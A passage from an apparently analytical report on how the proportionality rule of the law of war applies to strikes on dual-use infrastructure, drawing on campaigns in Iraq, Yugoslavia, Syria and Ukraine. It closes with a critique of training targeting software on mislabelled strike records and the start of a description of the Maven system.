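On Schmitt's approach, the status of the other 29 flats depends on whether the air force can hit the storage flat alone. If it can, they are civilian objects, and demolishing the building would be an indiscriminate attack. If it cannot, their destruction does not count as civilian damage, as on the whole-object view.

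The families would also lose their homes at short notice. Some experts at the 2016 meeting would count that displacement as harm in itself. Others would count it only if the attacker could foresee that it would lead to death or injury, for example in freezing weather.

The experts considered a scenario in which an enemy command post is in a crowded city centre, where a direct attack would be disproportionate. A power station on the outskirts supplies the command post, the population and the local hospitals. The attacker proposes to destroy the power station instead.

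Under the whole-object view, commanders do not count damage to the turbines and buildings as a civilian loss, even though most of the station's electricity goes to civilians. They do count harm to the station's workers. The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual had suggested that harm to workers in places such as munitions factories would not make an attack disproportionate, but a 2016 amendment requires commanders to consider it. Commanders also count patients who are likely to die when the hospitals lose power, because civilians harmed by the attack count wherever they are. Under the civilian-part view, commanders also count the loss of the station's civilian function.

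The two views treat the main losses in these examples as follows:

| Expected loss | Whole-object view | Civilian-part view |
|---|---|---|
| Residents or workers killed inside the target | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to neighbouring houses | Counts | Counts |
| The 29 flats without weapons | Does not count | Counts |
| The power station's value to civilians | Does not count | Counts |
| Hospital patients who die in the power cut | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
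| Inconvenience from a short power cut | Does not count | Does not count |

The choice of view therefore matters more for the flats than for the power station. Most of the loss from destroying a block of flats is the homes themselves, whereas the gravest harm from stopping a power station happens elsewhere, to people whom both views protect. Kolb and Germanier classify deaths in a hospital that loses power as a matter of internal proportionality, because they result from the loss of the station's civilian output. That label can be misleading, since a government may reject internal proportionality and still count those deaths. The American manual does so, giving the loss of power at a connected hospital as an example of harm that a commander must consider.

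Experts still disagree about whether to count the loss of a service when the loss seriously disrupts civilian life without foreseeably injuring anyone or damaging anything. Most of the experts would ask whether people use a bridge to reach their fields, work or essential supplies, and whether they have another route. One expert would count the loss of the bridge only if it could be expected to lead to death, injury or damage to other objects.

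### How far down the chain a planner must look

Reverberating effects are harms that follow from the loss of a service, such as illness after a power cut stops water treatment. The Protocol neither mentions nor excludes them. It requires the military advantage to be "concrete and direct", but the civilian harm need only be "expected". The conference that drafted the Protocol also rejected attempts to limit incidental losses to the immediate vicinity of the target.

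Most lawyers now accept that foreseeable reverberating effects count. In a 2022 political declaration, states agreed to consider the indirect effects of attacks in populated areas when they can reasonably foresee them. By May 2025, 88 countries had endorsed it, including the United States. The American manual is narrower and counts only "immediate or direct harms" that foreseeably result from the attack. It excludes, for example, the jobs lost when an attacker destroys a tank factory. But it does count a hospital's loss of power, so the disagreement is mainly about how many steps of cause and effect a planner must follow.

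One expert at the 2016 meeting would have counted only losses a single causal step from the attack. A legal scholar has suggested a time limit, with planners generally looking days and weeks ahead, but not months and years. Several other experts found no legal basis for such limits. They argued that if a commander expects an attack to cause deaths next year, those deaths count. Time matters because later effects are usually harder to predict. Their reading seems better, because "expected" describes what the commander anticipates, not when it will happen.

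Some harm is still too remote to count. One expert gave the example of a warship sunk in the Strait of Hormuz. The sinking might raise oil prices, which might force a distant government to cut bread subsidies, which might lead to deaths from malnutrition. The commander would not have to count those deaths. But the experts generally agreed that a commander attacking the power station must consider the hospitals and the drinking-water system, whose loss of power they treated as a direct result of the attack. Some would also include damage to sewers and the loss of refrigerated food. They disagreed about heating, although several thought it relevant where people might freeze.

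The treaty's wording creates a further difficulty for water, because it refers to "injury" and does not mention illness. A few experts argued that illness counts. One thought it absurd to count a broken sewage pipe but not the illness of children whose kindergarten it floods. A few others would count only the risk that someone dies. If they are right, a waterborne disease outbreak that makes thousands ill but kills very few would weigh little in the judgment.

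The experts agreed that commanders must seek relevant information that is reasonably available and consult specialists when they can. A commander therefore cannot avoid counting harm by failing to look for it. Some experts thought the law could require specialist advice in certain cases, such as an epidemiologist's advice before a strike in a country with weak health services and widespread waterborne disease. Planners have more time for such advice when they prepare target lists in advance, as the American-led coalition did before invading Iraq in 2003. Software that predicts power cuts could also help commanders foresee more of the harm.

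A commander must consider foreseeable harm even when its amount is uncertain. Suppose a hospital has generators and enough fuel for a week, but nobody knows whether more fuel will arrive. The commander cannot calculate how many patients will die, but can foresee some effect on their care. Experience also makes harm more foreseeable. One expert said that after the 1991 power cuts in Iraq, attackers could no longer call such effects hypothetical. In 2003 the coalition attacked switching stations instead of power stations because switching stations were easier to repair, although another expert thought this choice might have reflected policy rather than law.

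Most of the experts would not let an attacker lower its estimate of the expected harm by assuming that someone will repair the damage, because the attacker may fail to capture the area and the enemy may spend its resources on fighting instead. A few would accept a reasonable expectation of repair, for example if the enemy had always restored power quickly after earlier strikes. They acknowledged that quick repairs also reduce the military advantage, since engineers who reconnect the city in three days may reconnect the command post too.

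### Harm that builds up over many strikes

The proportionality rule applies to "an attack", which makes it poorly suited to a long campaign against an electricity network. If a city has ten substations and can manage with any six, an attacker who assesses each strike separately may find that the first four will cause no power cuts. The fifth will, so its planner should expect serious harm. If the attacker goes ahead, the sixth may appear less harmful than the fifth because the hospitals have already lost power. One of the 2016 experts said that existing power cuts cannot be attributed to a new attack. The first four strikes made the blackout possible, but their assessments include little or none of the harm.

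Other harm builds up more slowly, as engineers run out of spare parts and businesses close. The experts thought that economic losses with many causes over a long period were too loosely connected to any one attack to count. They considered such losses more relevant to the separate body of law that governs whether a state may resort to force and on what scale.

Hathaway and colleagues call the combined direct and indirect effects of many attacks over time "cumulative harm", and argue that planners should consider it. The rule's wording supports this argument less than it supports counting reverberating effects, because "expected" can cover a long chain of consequences from one attack but does not make many attacks count as one. Still, counting only the harm from each strike can skew the judgment, because attackers may count military gains that build up over a wider operation. An air force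 that justifies a strike by its contribution to shutting down the network should, in fairness, also count the strike's contribution to shutting off the city's water.

### Attacks with two purposes

A strike on a power station may have both a military and a coercive purpose. The air force may want to disable a command post, while the political leadership wants the population to go without heating until its government negotiates. Lattimer notes that different levels of command can have different purposes.

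Pressure on the opposing government does not count as a military advantage. If the leadership orders the strike to make civilians suffer, their suffering is also no longer incidental harm, and the attack may violate the principle of distinction, however small the harm or great the military advantage.

An attack can be a crime even if harming civilians is not its main aim, as the International Criminal Court's appeal judges confirmed in the case of Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese militia commander. The court has also issued arrest warrants for a Russian defence minister and three senior military officials over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. The suspects are accused of both directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm.

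Proving a coercive purpose is difficult because attackers rarely publish the intelligence behind a strike. Israel has argued that outsiders without it cannot reach sound legal conclusions about its attacks in Gaza. Lattimer accepts that this argument may defeat scrutiny of a single strike, but thinks it is harder to maintain when repeated attacks cause extensive damage. The Galić ruling allows a court to infer purpose from such a pattern. In doing so, the court can ask whether the attacker's weapons and methods were reasonably related to the military objective. For example, if disconnecting one line would have cut power to a command post, a strike that burns out every transformer is hard to explain by its military purpose alone.

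### How consistently experts judge proportionality

Even when planners agree on which losses count, they must decide how much harm is excessive. The law gives no formula for this, only the standard of the reasonable commander. Courts have decided few cases, and military manuals mostly offer easy examples. For example, an attacker may bomb an ammunition dump even if a farmer is ploughing nearby, but may not bomb a single fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city.

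In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested how far experts agree on harder cases. They surveyed 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each participant read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a relatively small air base. The researchers told participants that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage.

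Participants first said whether each object was a legitimate target. Those who said yes could then reject any civilian deaths, accept almost any number, set a maximum or decline to answer. The researchers varied the order of the two attacks and whether they were set in the past or the future. They also asked some participants about an attack that would kill 30 civilians, to test whether mentioning a number influenced the answers.

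More than nine in ten academics and officers accepted the headquarters as a legitimate target, compared with 74 percent of the public. Among participants who set a maximum number of deaths, the answers were as follows:

| | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
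| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

Even the middle half of the academics' limits for the headquarters varied by a factor of ten, and a few very large answers raised their average to 2,027 deaths. Lawyers and philosophers gave broadly similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience. Answers differed more by nationality. American academics and officers generally tolerated more deaths than their foreign counterparts, and agreed less among themselves.

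The experts did understand the principle. They chose the extreme answers less often than the public did and, on average, accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. Irrelevant details, including the mention of 30 deaths, influenced the academics, but the researchers found no such effect among the officers. In an earlier experiment, *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge targeted killings and also found that experts respond to relevant facts. Experts can therefore agree about which facts matter and in which direction, while disagreeing widely about how many deaths to accept.

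*Unreliable Protection*, the version that Statman and four colleagues published in a law journal in 2020, concludes that the findings cast doubt on whether the rule reliably protects civilians. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality* (2022), also casts doubt on whether experts can offer practical guidance in real cases. There is no set exchange rate between military value and civilian lives. As Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be."

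Two replies appeared with the 2019 study. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar, suggests that some of the disagreement may reflect different estimates of what each attack would achieve. This is plausible, since participants read only a short description and knew much less than a commander would. Amichai Cohen, a specialist in international law, argues that the rule protects civilians mainly by requiring commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards, and that it was never meant to produce a number. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan would also keep the rule, because experts still agree about extreme cases. Judging by their answers, most academics who set a limit would allow an attack on the headquarters that killed ten civilians and forbid one that killed 5,000, but they would be divided over one that killed 200.

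Judgments about infrastructure are probably even less consistent. For simplicity, the researchers told participants to consider only deaths, not injuries or damage to infrastructure. A commander who attacks a power station must also weigh illness, lost services and deaths that may occur weeks later.

This disagreement would carry over to a program that recommends strikes or checks proportionality judgments. If its developers used the American officers' answers to set its limit on civilian deaths, the limit would generally be higher than if they used the Israeli officers' answers, and neither limit could be shown to be correct. The developers would also have to decide whether to count the 29 flats, or a power station's value to civilians. A user who saw only the program's result might not notice that it depended on a contested reading of the law.

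## What earlier infrastructure campaigns showed

The effects of earlier strikes partly determine whether a planner should foresee that bombing a power station will cut off a town's water. Most of the evidence comes from five air campaigns since 1991. The campaigns also left thousands of records of what attackers chose to hit and why, which a developer could use to train or test targeting software.

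### Iraq, 1991

President George H. W. Bush gave the Pentagon considerable discretion over targets in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition attacked Iraq's electricity, transport, oil and media infrastructure. In its 1992 report to Congress, the Pentagon reasoned that many objects built for civilians may also serve military purposes. Crews normally attacked known dual-use sites at night, when fewer people would be inside or on the streets. This reduced deaths from the bombs but did not protect people who depended on the electricity.

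Hathaway and colleagues trace the term "dual use" in targeting to a 1990 article by W. Hays Parks, a legal adviser to the US Army. Parks considered attacks on dual-use objects lawful and held the defender and civilians themselves mainly responsible for preventing civilian casualties. The Pentagon may have been following his advice in Iraq. His view is hard to reconcile with the duty to take precautions, which binds the attacker even when the defender has mixed its forces with civilians.

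The Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), a study the US Air Force commissioned, found that the campaign put almost 88 percent of Iraq's generating capacity out of use. The planners wanted crews to hit switching yards and transformers but spare the generator halls, so that Iraq could restore power fairly soon after the war. The instruction was slow to reach the squadrons, and they bombed generator halls anyway.

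The effect on Iraq's army is harder to establish. Military headquarters had their own generators, and the ground war lasted about 100 hours. Thomas Griffith, a US Air Force major, wrote in a 1994 thesis that planners had considered electric power a critical target in every war since the Second World War. He concluded that attacking a national grid was rarely worthwhile, except to stop arms production in a long war of attrition. Some planners also had a political, rather than military, purpose. They told the Washington Post in 1991 that the damage would give the coalition leverage after the war, because Iraq could not repair its grid without foreign help.

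Water pumps and sewage works stopped when the power failed, and a Harvard team that toured Iraq that spring found cholera, typhoid and gastroenteritis spreading. The team predicted that at least 170,000 children under five would die over the following year from the delayed effects of the crisis.

The earlier figure was a forecast. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues later reached a lower estimate from interviews with families, in a household survey published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1992. They estimated about 46,900 more deaths than expected among children under five between January and August 1991. Beth Daponte, a demographer, used a demographic model to attribute about 111,000 deaths in 1991, among people of all ages, to the war's effects on health.

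None of these mortality figures isolates the effect of losing electricity, because in the same months Iraqis also lived under trade sanctions, and uprisings and their suppression drove many from their homes. Iraqi mortality figures from that decade also call for caution because Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli showed in 2017 that the Iraqi government had manipulated a 1999 survey behind some very high estimates of child deaths under sanctions. That does not refute the 1992 survey, which other researchers conducted. There is strong evidence that the power cuts stopped water treatment and spread disease, but the number of resulting deaths remains uncertain.

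No international court has ruled on the electricity campaign, but it made such effects easier for later attackers to foresee.

### Yugoslavia, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop its government's campaign against Kosovo's Albanians. As the weeks passed, NATO accepted a wider range of dual-use targets. Aircraft attacked roads and bridges, oil refineries, a hydroelectric plant and factories that made petrochemicals and fertilizer. NATO justified attacking the factories by arguing that they supplied both military and civilian users.

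The United States pushed for broader attacks than some allies thought lawful. When those allies resisted, it set up a separate approval process for its own targets. The commanding general could approve operations predicted to kill fewer than twenty civilians, and all others went to a higher authority. This threshold determined who approved a strike, not whether it was lawful, since a strike expected to kill five civilians can still be excessive. After the war, the American government's audit office argued that the allies' restrictions had prolonged the conflict unnecessarily, but that argument is about effectiveness and doesn't show that the forbidden targets were lawful.

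On the night of 2 May, NATO attacked Serbia's electricity network with bombs that scattered fine carbon fibres over switching equipment. The fibres short-circuited the equipment without destroying it, and about 70 percent of Serbia lost power. Engineers could clear the fibres and reconnect customers fairly quickly, so the weapon did much less lasting harm than explosives would have, but NATO's advantage was also short-lived. NATO repeated the attacks, and later in May used explosives against the power system.

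NATO's military reason for attacking Serbia's power grid was that air defences and command posts drew on it. But its spokesman, Jamie Shea, also said that if President Milosevic wanted his people to have water and electricity, he had only to accept NATO's conditions. Limiting the damage to a temporary blackout is a sensible precaution when the purpose is to disable a radar for a night, but it does not make it lawful to cut power so that a population will press its government to give in.

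The attack on the Serbian state broadcaster's headquarters in Belgrade on 23 April raised a similar question. NATO said the broadcaster was part of the armed forces' communications network and also spread propaganda. The attack killed between 10 and 17 people, and the station was back on air within hours.

A committee set up by the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal examined this strike and other NATO attacks. It accepted that disrupting military communications could justify the strike, but thought its legality would be doubtful if propaganda were the only reason. It considered the number of deaths high but not clearly disproportionate. It also suggested that proportionality need not always be judged on one incident alone, since NATO had attacked the communications network as a whole. More generally, it observed that "opinions may differ" on whether dual-use objects are military objectives.

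In June 2000 the committee advised the prosecutor not to open an investigation into the bombing campaign, explaining that either the law was too unclear or investigators were unlikely to obtain enough evidence. The committee relied heavily on public documents and NATO's own statements, and no judge heard the case, so the report does not establish that the strikes were lawful.

### Iraq, 2003

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it limited the kind of damage it did to the electricity system. A US Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that American forces had attacked power distribution facilities rather than generating plants, mostly with carbon-fibre bombs. These attacks followed the 1991 planners' intentions more closely than the 1991 bombing had, and used the same type of weapon as the earlier strikes on Serbia.

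Human Rights Watch criticized the United States for not adequately explaining how the distribution facilities contributed to Iraq's military effort, or what definite advantage came from attacking them. Limits on the attacks do not answer that criticism, because attacking a switching station that supplies nothing of military importance is unlawful with any weapon. A short power cut also needs a clear military use, such as covering an advance on a particular night, because the advantage ends when power is restored.

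### Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018

The American-led air campaign against the Islamic State group produced a much larger public record. Over about eight years the coalition carried out at least 35,000 strikes, many of them in cities where the group had taken over civilian buildings and public services. For most of the period up to late 2017, US Central Command published daily strike summaries.

Hathaway and colleagues built a dataset from these summaries, examining 9,611 entries covering October 2014 to December 2018. One entry could include several strikes and targets, and the researchers counted 32,376 targets in all.

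First, a program reduced the words in each entry to their stems, so that "destroyed" and "destroy" became the same term. The researchers then removed verbs, numbers, place names and the name of the armed group. An entry about three strikes near the Syrian town of Abu Kamal, for example, left two targets, a wellhead and a tactical unit. People compiled the remaining terms into a list. When a single word was ambiguous, they read the surrounding text. "Facility" is vague by itself, so they treated "VBIED facility", meaning a workshop for car bombs, as a separate term.

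The researchers sorted the terms into fifteen categories, one for military personnel, equipment and facilities, and fourteen for objects with known civilian uses, including water and electrical infrastructure, homes, hospitals, schools, banks and vehicles. They assumed that the coalition had judged everything it intentionally targeted to be a lawful military objective, so a "dual-use" entry in the dataset is not a finding that a strike broke the law.

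Military personnel, equipment and facilities were the most common targets. Among dual-use objects, vehicles appeared more than 3,000 times and "terrain" more than 300 times. Electrical infrastructure was the least common category shown in the overall results. Hospitals, schools and religious sites did not appear, and a prison appeared once.

The pattern varied between the two largest battles. In Mosul, vehicles were the most common dual-use target, followed by transport infrastructure and then homes. In Raqqa, vehicles and transport infrastructure were again the top two, but homes ranked sixth, even though the coalition carried out 704 strikes a month there, compared with 189 in Mosul. The coalition had told Raqqa's residents to leave and Mosul's to stay indoors. The ground forces it supported in Raqqa also had fewer heavy weapons and needed more air support.

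The coalition destroyed all five of Mosul's main bridges to hinder the Islamic State group's resupply, and the group did not rebuild them. But the loss of the bridges also helped to trap civilians in the west of the city during the last months of the battle, and slowed reconstruction afterwards. At least 5,000 civilians died in the battle as a whole. The record does not show how many of them might have escaped over a bridge, or how much destroying the bridges shortened the fighting.

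Some of the dataset's categories are very broad. A pickup truck that a press release called an "ISIS vehicle" counts as dual-use because civilians also drive pickups, even if only fighters used that one. But the dataset almost certainly undercounts buildings and public services.

### Why the press releases undercount

The press releases usually named a target after the military use the coalition attributed to it. If fighters had an office in a school, a release might describe the target as an "ISIS headquarters". The researchers took each description at face value and counted such a target as military. They did this to show what the coalition's announcements disclosed, and they call the result a conservative estimate. The releases also listed intended targets, which were not always the objects hit, and later releases often named only the country.

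To check the announcements, the three researchers used more than 1,300 internal assessments of alleged civilian casualties, which one of them, Azmat Khan, obtained by suing the Pentagon. They also used more than 190 strike videos and Khan's reporting from the sites. Another, Mara Revkin, interviewed people who had worked in public services under the Islamic State group and surveyed 1,458 residents of Mosul.

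Several facilities looked quite different in these other sources:

| Site | Coalition's description | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|---|
| Water-treatment plant, Qayyarah, 2015 | Car-bomb factory | The town's main treatment plant, where the group also stored explosives |
| Electricity department, East Mosul, 2015 | Explosives factory with a "single use" | A large complex in a residential district, with weapons stored in part of it |
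| Electricity hub for a housing complex, western Mosul, 2016 | "ISIS facility" | It powered flats where some civilian families still lived |
| Water company, al-Jarnia, Syria, 2016 | "ISIS headquarters building" | The target was inside a local water facility |
| Tabqa Dam, Syria, 2017 | "Terrain denial" | The main source of water, power and irrigation for the Raqqa area |
| Wheat mill near Tal Afar, Iraq, 2017 | Weapons factory | A source said after the strike that it also distributed rations to civilians |

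In most of these cases the coalition had some evidence of military use, and such use can make a whole facility a military objective. The more serious problem was that officials often recorded the military use but not the civilian one. A commander who doesn't know that a facility also supplies a town's water has no reason to consider how an attack would affect that supply.

The coalition struck the Qayyarah plant's compound three times and left the plant unable to function. It first denied striking the plant, because the nearest strike in its logs was more than 600 metres away. After journalists presented the coalition's own videos of the attacks, officials explained that a log might record a single set of coordinates for several hits.

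The attack on Mosul's electricity department killed at least eighteen civilians. Some of them had rushed out to help the wounded before another strike hit about forty minutes after the first. The coalition twice rejected reports of civilian deaths, but years later it accepted that eighteen civilians had died. In its assessment, the coalition acknowledged that the site had formerly been a storage warehouse for the electricity department but still attributed no civilian function to it.

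The logged locations of other strikes were also unreliable. Some were off by as much as five miles, and officers who assessed casualties sometimes warned that the logs were inaccurate. The coalition still dismissed some reports of civilian deaths because it could find no matching strike in the logs.

Khan and her colleagues visited sites they could reach, and the internal assessments existed only where somebody had alleged civilian harm. These cases are not a random sample, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of the 32,376 targets the coalition misclassified. But they show that errors reached the final records even after an internal review.

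### Changes to no-strike status

The American no-strike list should have protected many of these places. Dams, waterworks, hospitals, schools, religious sites and prisons are in its most sensitive category, and planners must complete a demanding procedure to remove a site from the list. According to the records, this protection failed in several ways.

In May 2017, coalition observers watched three apparent hostages enter an Islamic State prison near Mayadin, Syria. The prison was on the no-strike list, but the following month officials removed its protection because it was "performing a military function for ISIS", and aircraft destroyed it five days later. The coalition accepted that eight civilians had died, while local reports put the number above forty. The coalition's assessment described the building as under the group's exclusive control and without a civilian function. An armed group's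 control of a building does not rule out civilians inside, especially when the building is a prison.

In March 2017, American forces struck a mosque complex at al-Jinah, Syria, that was not on the no-strike list, although some members of the intelligence team knew the buildings were part of a religious site. A United Nations commission concluded that the attack killed 38 civilians and that American forces had failed to take all feasible precautions. The Pentagon acknowledged one civilian death.

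The list also became outdated. When fighting made Mosul's large hospitals unsafe or inaccessible, residents turned houses into clinics. After reports that a strike in March 2017 had hit an emergency hospital, assessors checked the buildings against a military database and dismissed the claim. Their assessment does not mention any attempt to find out whether the database included makeshift hospitals.

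A special operations unit bypassed the normal procedure when it struck the Tabqa Dam. The dam was on the no-strike list, and engineers at the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned against striking it. The unit described the strike as emergency self-defence, although the coalition's own record contained no mention of heavy fire or an enemy attack. Three 2,000-pound bombs started a fire in the control room and disabled equipment, and the reservoir began to rise. Hundreds of thousands of people lived in the valley below. The two sides paused fighting so that workers could make repairs. Soon afterwards, a coalition strike killed three of those workers in their van.

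Hathaway and colleagues think the attack on the dam may have broken the rule protecting works that contain dangerous forces. The other cases are harder to judge because they depend on what commanders could reasonably have known. In some, the coalition's intelligence included signs of civilian use. Before a strike on a supposed weapons-manufacturing site in western Mosul, for instance, observers saw three children on the roof. Officials decided that the expected harm was proportionate, and ground reporting later showed that the building was a family home.

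The Pentagon also had little basis to learn about reverberating effects. It tracked deaths and injuries that weapons or operations caused directly, but not deaths from dirty water after a strike on a treatment plant. In Raqqa, people queued at wells after the pipes failed, and residents told Amnesty International that coalition aircraft often bombed those queues. The Pentagon's records could include the people killed in those bombings, but would leave out anyone who fell ill from drinking unsafe water.

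### Ukraine since 2022

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system every autumn and winter since October 2022. Researchers at Yale's School of Public Health identified 223 Russian strikes on power infrastructure between October 2022 and April 2023. The World Bank reported that by the end of that winter, attacks on at least 112 energy targets had damaged more than half of the country's energy infrastructure. The strike count may include several strikes on the same target, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

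The attacks grew larger and more frequent in later years. In October 2025 they blacked out all of Chernihiv, a city of nearly 280,000 people, according to Amnesty International's *Russia/Ukraine* (2025). In a February 2026 raid on the Odesa region, Ukrainian forces stopped 110 of 125 drones, but the attack still left 95,000 people without electricity, according to JURIST's *Russia attacks on Ukraine energy grid cause severe harm, Amnesty Intentional says* (2026).

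The campaign intensified again before the winter of 2026–27. On the night of 13 October 2026, Russia significantly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power, by President Zelensky's count. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026) also reports that the grid operator advised households and businesses to get their own power supplies. RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity* reports that another 600,000 people lost electricity in the Dnipropetrovsk region alone on 8 November. Later that month strikes damaged high-voltage substations and other facilities across six regions, according to Open Magazine's *Russia attacks Ukraine energy infrastructure in six regions as winter pressure mounts* (2026).

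Repeated strikes make these totals a poor guide to how long the harm lasts. *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that new attacks were damaging equipment before crews could finish repairing it. An attacker who plans to strike the same equipment again cannot reasonably rely on engineers restoring power within days.

1News' *What international law says about Russia striking Ukraine's energy grid* (2026) reports that Russia calls its attacks on the grid a legitimate part of its military campaign. The International Bar Association's *Strategy of darkness* summarizes the Kremlin's stated aim as degrading Ukraine's military-industrial complex. Cutting power to an arms factory could serve that aim, but Russia rarely explains its legal reasons for choosing particular targets, so outsiders cannot match most of the damaged substations to a factory or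 a base. Global Rift judges that the campaign has not broken Ukraine's will to fight, which appears to be its aim. That judgment does not cover how much arms production Ukraine has lost.

The civilian effects are much better documented. *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026) reports the findings of a UN commission of inquiry that drew on the accounts of 255 people who lived through the winter of 2025–26. Temperatures fell to minus 21°C, and millions of people went for long periods without heating, electricity, water or gas. Older people and those with reduced mobility could not risk using the lifts during air-raid alerts, so they stayed in unheated flats. A man in Kyiv said he tried to stay awake all night because he feared dying of cold in his sleep.

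### The legal case against Russia's campaign

The International Criminal Court began with the first winter of attacks. In March 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for Lieutenant General Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range aviation, and Admiral Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June they issued warrants for Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic's *Airstrikes and Atrocities* (2025) lists all four.

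The charges can stand even if some of the installations were military objectives, because the judges considered the expected civilian harm from attacking those clearly excessive. A defendant who proved that one substation supplied an army base would still have to answer the charge of causing excessive civilian harm. The judges also cited the crime against humanity of other inhumane acts. The court needs much stronger proof to convict than to issue a warrant, and it cannot try suspects in their absence.

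On 26 October 2026, the UN commission concluded that Russian authorities had committed crimes against humanity in their attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure, as well as the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects. An earlier report by the commission had found only that the energy attacks might amount to crimes against humanity, according to Ukrinform's *Russian attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure may amount to crimes against humanity*. The commission now found that commanders knew people depended on the heating plants they targeted. It also found that the attacks followed a state policy of depriving civilians of essential services and making them suffer, which, if correct, means the suffering was not incidental harm.

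Evidence of intent has continued to appear, though much of it comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. Ukraine has said that an intercepted document shows a Russian plan to cripple the grid with ballistic missiles and jet-powered drones, according to The Irish Times' *Russia plans most powerful blow yet to freeze Ukraine this winter* (2026). Even if the document is authentic, a plan to disable a grid does not by itself show whether the purpose was military. The commission based its conclusion on broader evidence, including official Russian declarations about further attacks and the repetition of the strikes over several winters.

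Lawyers are still examining the finding. *Russia's Strikes on Ukraine's Energy Infrastructure as a Crime Against Humanity* (Schmitt, 2026) considers whether the strikes were both a war crime and a crime against humanity. A court would test the commission's evidence in ways that an inquiry cannot.

There is also less evidence about Ukrainian attacks on energy infrastructure in Russia and in occupied territory. The commission examined these attacks but could not investigate their effects, because Russia refused access and did not answer its requests for information. The Public International Law and Policy Group's *International Humanitarian Law in Focus* (2025) argues that the strikes are lawful because they hit militarily relevant facilities that earn revenue for Russia's war, and because Ukraine tries to limit civilian harm. The revenue part of that argument depends on the disputed war-sustaining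 doctrine.

In November 2022 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, said of the campaign in Ukraine that deliberate attacks on the civilian grid that cause excessive harm are a war crime. The Pentagon's manual, however, describes power stations as generally important enough to a state's military functions to qualify as military objectives. Hathaway and colleagues see a contradiction. The two positions can be reconciled, because Milley specified deliberate targeting and excessive harm, but only if each station is still assessed individually rather than judged by the manual's general description.

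### What software would learn from past target decisions

A program trained on the coalition's strike summaries would learn how officials described targets rather than what the targets were. The Qayyarah treatment plant would appear as a car-bomb factory. The program might then associate tanks, pipes and pumping equipment with weapons production, and its developers would see no error because its answer matched the record.

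Testing the program on the same kind of record would hide the problem. Suppose a developer has 1,000 past strikes labelled as attacks on weapons sites, but 50 of them hit working water or power facilities that fighters had never used. A program that reproduces every label scores 100 percent despite repeating all 50 mistakes, while one that correctly classifies those 50 facilities as civilian scores 95 percent.

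Armed forces have fuller records than the press releases, and better records would help, but even the internal casualty assessments contained wrong locations and incomplete descriptions of civilian use. A developer who matched satellite images to a strike log with a location five miles off would train the program on the wrong building. Lists of completed strikes also omit the objects that lawyers or commanders rejected, so they contain few examples of when not to attack.

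Even a correct decision that an object was a military target may be a bad precedent, because the object can later lose that status. Militaries have also treated the same class of object differently in different wars. Crews bombed Iraqi generator halls in 1991, while American forces said they spared generating plants in 2003. A program trained on both campaigns would have to learn why the choices differed, and target lists seldom include enough of the reasoning.

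Hathaway and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each expansion of dual-use targeting becomes a precedent for the next war. Software could strengthen that effect. Lawyers can at least dispute a precedent when somebody cites it, but a program might rank power stations higher because of earlier strikes without showing which ones influenced the result.

Independent evidence from the ground would make a better test. Developers would need to record each object's physical type, civilian use, military use and the date of the evidence separately, and enter "unknown" where nobody had checked. Cases in which investigators later overturned the official account, such as Mosul's electricity department, would be especially useful. A program that still labels the Mosul complex "single use" has clearly failed, although there are too few such cases to represent a whole campaign.

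The gap in the records is widest for civilian harm. The Pentagon did not track deaths from the loss of clean water, so a program trained on its files cannot learn how many to expect. If developers treat the missing deaths as zeros, the program will predict that bombing a water treatment plant harms only people within reach of the blast.

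## How AI systems find and recommend targets

The best-known systems that help armed forces find targets are the American Maven Smart System and Israel's Gospel. The evidence about Maven is fairly good. Pentagon officials have demonstrated it in public, the agency that develops its image analysis describes it online, and the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson interviewed many of its builders for her 2026 book *Project Maven*. The evidence about the Gospel comes from a few Israeli statements and journalists' anonymous sources. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) warns that outsiders struggle to establish which technologies such a system contains or what part it played in a particular use of force.

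### From image to recommendation in Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects automatically in drone video, because the military recorded far more video than analysts could watch. The project later produced the Maven Smart System, a map-based program whose main contractor is the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, describes how the system works. An electrical substation might pass through it as follows.

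First, the system gathers data. According to Manson, US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Useful sources for targeting include satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts once had to consult these on separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran the project, said his colleagues used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

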